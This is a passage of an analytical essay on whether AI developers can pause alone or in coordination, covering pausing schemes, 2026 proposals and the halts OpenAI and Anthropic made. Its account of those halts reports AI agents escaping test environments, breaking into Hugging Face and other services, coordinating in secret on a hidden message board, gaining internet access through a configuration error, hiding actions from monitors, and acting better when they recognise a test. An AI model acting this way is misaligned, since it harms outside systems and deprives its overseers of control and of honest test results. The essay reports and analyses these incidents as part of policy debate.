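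Whether conditional promises can solve this problem depends on what each company wants. If A and B would each be willing to stop once sure that the other would too, they need only a credible promise and a way to check it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would also prefer a joint stop to a race, but would do better still by continuing while the other stopped. Promises alone will not hold in that case, so the companies also need a penalty for breaking them.

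Karnofsky doesn't think the present situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because he expects some companies to exploit a rival's pause. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too, so this doesn't prove that coordination is hopeless. For that, he would need to show that some rivals would refuse even a joint stop they could trust, which may be true.

He also says he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. This sits awkwardly with the policy he led, which presents the change as a response to "a collective action problem". If some rivals would never agree to stop, the promise to match competitors with strong safety measures will rarely apply. Tech Trenches made a similar point when it called Anthropic's offer to slow down only if every rival joined in "a pledge that never has to be kept".

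Karnofsky answers that dropping a promise to pause is different from promising to carry on. He would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause or slowdown looked like a real alternative. He also thinks Anthropic would have encouraged a race to the bottom more by waiting to drop the promise until a dangerous model was nearly ready than by dropping it early and on principle.

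GovAI reacted badly to the change at first but came to prefer it. Its researchers had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they decided that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more about their risks in return. They added that if collective action really is the problem, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should push harder for regulation. Several months later, in November, Amodei proposed laws to slow the whole field, which partly answers that criticism.

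### Whether rivals speed up when one developer stops

There is little direct evidence that a lone halt makes rivals move faster or take more risks. Anthropic's policy describes the danger as likely enough to prepare for, but does not claim that Anthropic has observed it. Karnofsky is also making a prediction when he says a pause would help rivals raise money and recruit.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Rivals catch up with a leader that waits even if they continue at their old speed, so this example does not show that anyone sped up.

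To show that developer A's pause changed what developer B did, researchers would need to know what B had planned before A stopped. They could compare B's planned training dates, spending and time for safety tests with what it did afterwards, but companies rarely publish such plans. If B is already using every chip it can get, it may have little room to speed up and might respond by testing less, which outsiders would find harder to see than an earlier release.

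Some of Amodei's own reasoning suggests that a company known for pausing might attract some researchers as well as lose others. He defends what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices and competition pushes others to copy them. He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The argument depends on his own account of Anthropic's influence being right.

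Amodei also says this strategy works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for one that is behind. Mowshowitz uses this concession against him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic, by racing ahead, encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), when it could promote better safety practices from second place. A company that can still influence its rivals from second place has less to fear from a pause than Anthropic's policy suggests.

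If being ahead speeds up the whole field, as Amodei accepts, the leader's halt might slow its rivals, who would have less to copy and less pressure to keep up. In the two-developer example, B's risk could then fall below 6% after A stopped, which would make the world safer on both counts.

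## The view that one crossed threshold should halt every developer

If one developer's pause can fail because its rivals carry on, one remedy is for the rivals to pause too. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett at GovAI, proposes a five-step scheme in which every frontier developer would stop certain work whenever one of them found a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model.

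1. Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back its release. The developer does the same with similar models, limits access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator tells the other developers, who stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
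4. The developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and strengthens its safeguards.
5. Developers resume the work only once they reach a set safety threshold.

An open letter earlier that year had called for a temporary moratorium regardless of test results. Alaga and Schuett instead wanted a halt that would be triggered by every seriously dangerous model but would otherwise be rare, because stopping a whole field is intrusive. They left the thresholds for others to set. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause development if sufficiently dangerous abilities were found. The survey statement did not specify whether labs other than the one that found them should also pause.

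### One failed test, from alarm to restart

In the earlier example, company A's model M let beginners finish 9 of 20 planning tasks for making a pathogen. Suppose A, B and C have all hired the same auditor, which fails any model that lets beginners finish 8 or more. A stops training M, cancels the launch, restricts an older model built in much the same way, and withholds a paper on its training method.

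The auditor tells B and C that a model has failed the biology test, without passing on A's designs. B is six months behind A but is training a model on much the same scientific text, so it stops. C's model is about as large as M, but C trained it almost entirely on software. C therefore argues that it should not have to stop, and the scheme has no rule for settling this.

A moves M to computers with no outside connection. Staff trace much of its skill to a collection of laboratory protocols in the training data, so they retrain M to suppress that knowledge and add filters. The auditor requires a better test result to restart than to continue without a pause, because a model near the threshold could pass by luck. A can resume only if beginners using the repaired M finish no more than 5 of the 20 tasks. After ten weeks they finish 4, and A resumes. B must make its own repairs and pass the same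 test.

This time B can't launch a model with poor filters the way it did when A delayed its release alone. If B also needs ten weeks, A keeps its six-month lead.

Model abilities could jump suddenly after the halt if staff at both companies spend the ten weeks improving their methods on small models, then apply all those improvements at once. Alaga and Schuett therefore want the halt to slow research into new capabilities as well as releases. That is hard to arrange because some safety techniques also make models more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a halt.

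### From public pressure to law

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can make a developer stop.

| Version | Who runs the tests | What holds a developer to the halt | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
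| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor, under a contract with each developer | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator that can investigate and fine | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

They like the voluntary version least, because a single developer that stays out might cause severe harm. A contract would bind developers more firmly, but a company could still pay the penalty and continue development. They think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, although developers might be reluctant to give one organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars. In the long run they favour a legal requirement, the only version in which a democratic institution takes part in the decision to stop.

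### The proposals of 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior scientists at Google DeepMind and Meta. They argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to deliberately slow the whole frontier.

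The statement sets no threshold, is not binding, and does not specify who would decide on a slowdown. It calls for only the ability to slow down, which may be why people at rival companies could all sign it. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, adds in a personal comment that the idea works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

Amodei went further in the autumn. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he proposed five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

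- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
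- Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors, except in safety work.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The last principle comes closest to a field-wide capability threshold. A qualified agency would set the levels, though Amodei gives no values for them. He prefers this approach to a cap on computing power. The law would bind only frontier companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic had already suggested in June that rules cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Amodei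 wants compliance to be compulsory, as in aviation, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on limits among themselves. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. One example he gives of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The duty to stop would begin when a developer reached the limit. He does not choose the milestone, and according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also leaves open how to measure it and who would check it.

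Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, even if the AI shares human values, because people may be unable to control something they cannot understand. They would also require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first test would concern monitorability, whether people can still tell what a model is doing. They argue that shared standards would stop a careful company from losing ground to a careless one.

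OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people calls for every frontier developer to take part, but it names no verifier, no penalty and no specific role for governments, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Sam Altman calls the limits a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

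### A shared alarm or a shared limit

Under the scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, a failed test at developer A also stops similar work at developer B, even if B's own model has not failed any test. The 2026 plans from Amodei and OpenAI's leaders would hold every developer to the same threshold, but B would stop only when its own model reached it. Under Amodei's plan, regulators could step in earlier if they judged B's model an unacceptable risk, but A's failure would not stop B automatically.

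The choice matters a great deal to the leading company. If A is six months ahead and has to stop for ten weeks, a shared alarm preserves its lead, provided that B stops for as long. Under a shared limit, B keeps training during those ten weeks and narrows the gap to less than four months. A might therefore try harder to avoid pausing under a shared limit, for instance by arguing that its model has not reached the threshold.

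A shared limit is easier to justify to B, though, because it lets B work until B's own model becomes dangerous. It may protect the public just as well, if B does stop at the threshold and its tests reveal the danger in time. A shared alarm protects better against a danger that B has not thought to test for.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Shared limits need a measure that works in every company, and Pachocki suggests perplexity, used with other tests. A language model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

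log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct one. Perplexity is the exponential of this number, and lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tests its models on data kept out of their training, mainly its own internal code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40%, then 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

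Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. Most tests eventually stop being informative because models get nearly everything right, but Pachocki expects progress in prediction to stay informative. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* includes that comment and praise from Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, who calls perplexity a natural metric to track and limit.

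Perplexity's greatest weakness as a limit is that it measures only pretraining. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from teaching models to reason before answering, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have stopped that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their perplexity. A developer could also put more effort into these later stages to stay within the limit.

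Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose company A's model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and company B's divides it into 800 with an average loss of 0.95. B's model looks worse, but its total loss is 760 against 800 for A's, so it predicted the passage better. Measuring loss per byte of text would correct for this. Microsoft avoided the problem by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with permission, using the same system of tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But other outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures while the test consists of private code, and if OpenAI published the code, developers could train their models on it.

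Commentators also disagree about what OpenAI's figures show. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph partly reflects how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. This is a serious problem for a threshold, because regulators could not say what danger a limit of, say, 0.70 would prevent. Equal changes in the score would not represent equal risks either, since small improvements may bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the lowest possible score, which is unknown.

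Perplexity therefore seems better suited as a trigger for mandatory thorough testing than as the sole trigger for a mandatory halt.

### Which rival models a halt should cover

Alaga and Schuett say that a failed test should stop work on "similar" models but do not define "similar". They mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. Each can misclassify models. A rule based on size would stop C's software model in the earlier example, although C had left out the biology that made M dangerous. It would also miss a small model that had learned the same biology from better data.

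Perplexity would not show which other models to halt, because models with similar scores can have very different abilities, as GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 do. A rule that halted every model with a score close to that of the one that crossed the threshold could stop many harmless models and still miss one that had become dangerous through reinforcement learning.

The most direct approach is to test each rival's model for the ability that caused the alarm. But if B stops only when its own model fails, one crossing no longer halts every developer, and the rule only holds each of them to the same limit. A compromise would give each rival a few days to run the test that M failed and require it to stop if it could not rule out the ability. C could then continue after showing that its software model was no help with biology, while B would have to stop if its half-trained model gave an unclear result. In a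 false alarm, B would lose a few days instead of ten weeks.

How broad the halt should be also depends on the cause of the failure. If A's staff find that M learned its skill from a particular set of documents, only developers that used similar documents need to worry. If the skill emerged from general improvements in pretraining, every model near the frontier may have it too. The auditor may not know which explanation is right when it raises the alarm, so the first halt would probably have to be broad, and the auditor could narrow it later.

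### Whether a developer would hide a failed test

A joint halt removes one of a developer's main reasons for hiding a failed test, the fear that rivals will pull ahead. This weakens the objection that developers would be more likely to hide a failed test if it halted the whole field.

Suppose that stopping would cost A $2 billion in delayed sales and, if its rivals continued, another $3 billion from losing its lead. If outsiders discovered that A had hidden the result, it would lose $10 billion in fines and business. A company that cared only about money would hide the result whenever $10 billion times the chance of discovery was less than the cost of stopping. If it had to stop alone, it would hide the result when that chance was below 50%. If its rivals had to stop too, stopping would cost only $2 billion, so it would hide the result only when the chance was below 20%.

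By the same arithmetic, some companies could gain by failing a test on purpose. If C's rivals are about to launch products that would take $3 billion of its sales, a joint halt that costs C $2 billion leaves it better off. Alaga and Schuett worry that leading developers might trigger halts to hold competitors back and that trailing developers might do so to catch up. They recommend transparent tests and whistleblower protections, since faking a failure would probably require several teams to cooperate.

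But transparency makes another kind of cheating easier. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them while leaving the dangerous ability in place, so Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test data and methods private. An independent auditor could keep the questions secret from developers and let other experts review them in confidence. The auditor would also need to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers receive. OpenAI's own documents showed that the GPT-4 released in 2023 differed from the version outsiders had examined.

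Amodei's embedded evaluators should make it harder for a company to conceal results. But Mowshowitz says developers that promised "employee-like access" are not yet providing all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even an honest company that gives outsiders full access could miss a failure if its model recognised the test and behaved better than usual. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested, so a scheme that relies on failed tests may become less reliable as models become more dangerous.

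### Those who want a ban

Some critics think waiting for a failed test is a mistake. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human performance in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules. According to the sponsors' summary, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would bind every person and organisation in the country, and offenders would face up to 20 years in prison.

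Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. After Amodei published his five principles, Casar repeated that slowing down was not enough.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, make a strong case for going further than Amodei. They argue that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval" (Common Dreams, 2026). If they are right, their argument also undermines Alaga and Schuett's scheme, because evaluations may never flag a dangerous model.

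The Sanders and Casar bill only partly avoids this problem. Its pause would not require showing that a model was dangerous, but it would end once the new rules were in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, so officials would have to judge each one. The permanent ban would also require someone to decide whether an AI would exceed human performance in most fields, preferably before a developer built it.

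Amodei has not fully answered those who want everyone to stop. A worldwide pause would address his concern about authoritarian states but not his other objections, which are that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered.

### Regulatory capture and the case against any slowdown

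Other critics fear that the rules would benefit the largest companies through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the businesses it oversees. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the argument of Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

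The exemption for smaller companies partly answers this objection. A start-up would not have to meet Anthropic's proposed rules until it was training very large models and had the required revenue or research spending. But a company trying to overtake the leaders would eventually come under those rules, and a field-wide pause would then keep it behind them. The objection to unaccountable officials is also fair, and Amodei's call for clear procedures only begins to answer it.

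Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, suspects that the large companies want weak rules. He likes much of Amodei's essay but says that Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law, and that companies should remain liable for harm their carelessness causes even if they follow the rules. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will still oppose strong laws, and says it could prove him wrong by publicly backing one.

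President Trump rejects slowing down. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him telling the United Nations in September that America would "encourage it, not rein it in". Chinese state media have also attacked the idea. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

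In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought the fear that China would catch up during a pause was exaggerated. They expected pauses to be short, and they expected limits on chip exports and the caution of Chinese companies to slow China down. Amodei now says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies stopped, a ten-week halt could use up between a fifth and two-fifths of a lead that size. They could probably stay ahead through one such halt, but a scheme that stopped them every time any model failed an evaluation might erase their lead within a year or two.

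## What happened when developers paused alone in 2026

Nobody has tried a field-wide pause, but OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their work several times in 2026. These halts are the first practical evidence on whether one developer can bear the consequences of stopping and how its rivals respond.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. According to OpenAI staff, the AI agents had worked together for months beforehand and left one another notes on a message board that no employee knew about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said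 that closely tracking what agents do is a basic part of monitoring them.

No customer was involved, so the break-in resembles the training accident in the earlier examples.

Other developers had similar accidents. Axios reports that Anthropic found its models had also breached real systems during tests. A news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026) says a model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after a testing company set up its environment wrongly. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

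### The halts and what prompted them

Only some of the year's halts had anything to do with a capability threshold.

| Trigger | Developer | What stopped | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | OpenAI | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | From July, restarted piece by piece |
| Accident | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | July and August, for several weeks |
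| Accident | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | About 20 September to 1 October |
| Accident and possible threshold | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
| Accident and possible threshold | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Possible threshold | OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August, restarted piece by piece |
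| Safety standards not met | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November |
| Misuse filters not good enough | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November, with no end date |
| Precaution | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January at the earliest |

Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model earlier in the year. When it released a safer version in June, a product manager said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

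### After an accident

OpenAI was already slowing down when it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The cause of the two-week halt in reinforcement learning is less clear. OpenAI's announcement on 18 August cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra results. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later said that the halt followed the break-in and was used to strengthen the training systems. The break-in and the Astra results probably both contributed.

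During those two weeks, staff attacked their own research systems to find weak points and extended their monitoring to more kinds of work. They kept the largest run paused for longer while they used smaller runs to study how the models behaved. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

About three weeks later, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them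 escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and restarted on 1 October.

The September halt is therefore over, but one restriction that came with it remains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without live internet access.

People outside OpenAI also benefited from the halt. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions.

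These events also show a weakness of pausing alone, because the developer decides when its own repairs are good enough. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August believing it had met its new requirements, but in September its own agents found several ways out. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

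In OpenAI's defence, its agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors. The halts also protected outsiders while they lasted, because the models weren't running and couldn't break into anything. But the August repairs did not keep the next model contained, so a developer may need to follow one short halt with another.

Anthropic's summer halts were narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

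### After a threshold

OpenAI's decision of 7 August is the clearest case of a halt prompted by a capability threshold. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, so it paused all internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The rules included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

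Work that already met the new rules continued. Eleven days later, OpenAI said that a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. According to Forlini, the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level. A partial halt is consistent with the framework's requirement for adequate safeguards during development if the safeguards on the remaining work were good enough, which OpenAI judged for itself.

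OpenAI did not formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, after the model had, in tests, found unknown flaws in well-defended software and built working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards were sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. By then the two-week halt was over and the largest run had restarted. The threshold would have stopped very little if OpenAI had waited for proof, rather than following its practice of acting when it could not rule out a danger.

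Anthropic did almost the opposite. In November it declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met, and later that month it announced a delay to its next model, but it did not give the threshold as the reason.

### Without a threshold or an accident

OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

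That was disappointing because the original Astra had done well on this kind of test. OpenAI had built tests that resembled the Hugging Face incident and gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests when its production safeguards were off, and the original Astra never did. The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a developer can't assume a repaired model's successor will behave as well, even if the two are closely related.

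Anthropic's delay is unusual because neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused it, according to Amodei, who wrote that the company acted "proactively" (The National). Anthropic would move pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend.

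Anthropic is building new computing systems to protect the weights and moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. They include several senior people who had led its work on making models more capable, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Dozens of others had moved in previous months. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help develop its successors.

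Alongside the training delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Neither measure stops Anthropic from using the models it already has.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this was voluntary. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice for reasons outsiders can't see. If the new computing systems were not ready in November, for example, Anthropic might have had to wait anyway and found it convenient to call the delay a pause. But an ordinary delay makes it harder to explain why the company moved senior researchers away from capability work.

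### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its safety requirements slow its releases, in addition to the cost and research delays it reported in August. It has not said how many customers or how much revenue it lost, or whether any rival benefited as a result. Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. He still expected to release new models soon, but said the pause would affect later releases.

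The few published figures concern computing. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A spokesperson said the company would not charge customers for this.

The monitoring may set OpenAI back more than the two-week halt. With a fixed computing budget, using a fifth more computing for each task means that OpenAI can run only 100 monitored tasks where it used to run 120, a loss of one-sixth. Over a year, that equals losing nearly nine weeks of this work. The comparison is rough, because the computing needed for monitoring varies widely between tasks and OpenAI has not said what share of its computing it now monitors. But a developer considering a pause should also count the safeguards it will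 have to keep running afterwards.

Anthropic has also acknowledged "costly delays" to its launches, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the six-week wait very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead.

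The delay may set Anthropic back less than six weeks, because staff can keep improving existing models during the wait. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a complete six-week halt would lose as much progress on such tasks as Anthropic used to make in about twelve weeks.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Karnofsky had predicted that a company pausing alone would look deluded and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money. The rise doesn't support his forecast, but it doesn't refute it either, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen far below their first-day peak, and Amodei's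 essay also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic could also afford to wait, since it had just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut.

OpenAI's August halt did not make the company look deluded either. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing should give a developer as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than impose a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but expected market pressure to affect how long it lasted. Karnofsky was probably thinking of a much longer halt, and a company that stopped for a year might get a less friendly reception.

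It is harder to judge whether the halts persuaded governments. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra. In the same weeks, members of Congress stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. They were responding to a series of security incidents, so the halts may have added little to what members had already learned from the break-ins.

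### What rivals did meanwhile

Anthropic did not declare a similar halt after OpenAI's announcements in August. It had published a 186-page risk report days before OpenAI revealed its two-week pause, when OpenAI was already restricting its work on Astra. In the report, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Axios called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been the more openly cautious company.

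Anthropic's summer halts complicate that contrast. Both companies restricted some reinforcement learning during roughly the same period, so OpenAI was not entirely alone. But the companies did not coordinate, and each attributed its halts to problems with its own models or safeguards. Anthropic also kept releasing new models in the autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable, two of its most advanced.

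Google is the clearest example of a rival that kept going. It released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. On 29 November, the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's progress to AI self-improvement.

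These releases show that Google did not stop, but not that it took advantage of anyone else's halt. All four models came out before Anthropic announced its delay, so Google could not have been responding to it. OpenAI's 11-day halt ended about two weeks before the first release, and developing a frontier model usually takes months. Google could have moved a launch date forward or shortened its final tests, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

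Comparing Google's pace before and after the pauses would not show whether they affected it either, because AI was also speeding up research over those months. Google might have released more models in the autumn even if OpenAI and Anthropic had never stopped. There is also no similar group of developers in which nobody paused to use as a comparison. The public record includes only the pauses that companies announced, and Google or Meta could have paused some training without saying so.

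Developers have copied one another's safety measures when doing so did not require a pause. After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised the same. This gives some support to Amodei's idea of a race to the top, although Mowshowitz says neither company has fully delivered the access it promised. A company also loses much more of its lead by halting training than by admitting evaluators, so a developer willing to copy a rival's promise on evaluators might still refuse to copy a pause.

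### How much a short halt can prove

In 2026, OpenAI stopped valuable training twice within about two months and remained at the frontier, which weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible for a developer to pause alone. The second halt also covered internal use of its frontier models, which a company can easily continue while telling the public that it has paused.

But nobody has tested an open-ended halt, the kind that most worries opponents of pausing alone. OpenAI's two general halts in training lasted 25 days in total, and both ended once its engineers had made repairs that took days or weeks. A developer waiting for a scientific breakthrough in alignment could not know when it would be able to restart. Its investors and staff might be much less patient, and rivals would have more time to take advantage of the pause.

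Almost everything outsiders know about why these companies halted, and what they lost by doing so, comes from the companies themselves. METR and Redwood examined some of OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI decided when to restart, and Anthropic will decide whether it has made enough progress by January. A further delay while Google continued to release models would better test whether a developer can keep waiting when its rivals do not.

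## Offensive cyber ability, with biological weapons as a comparison

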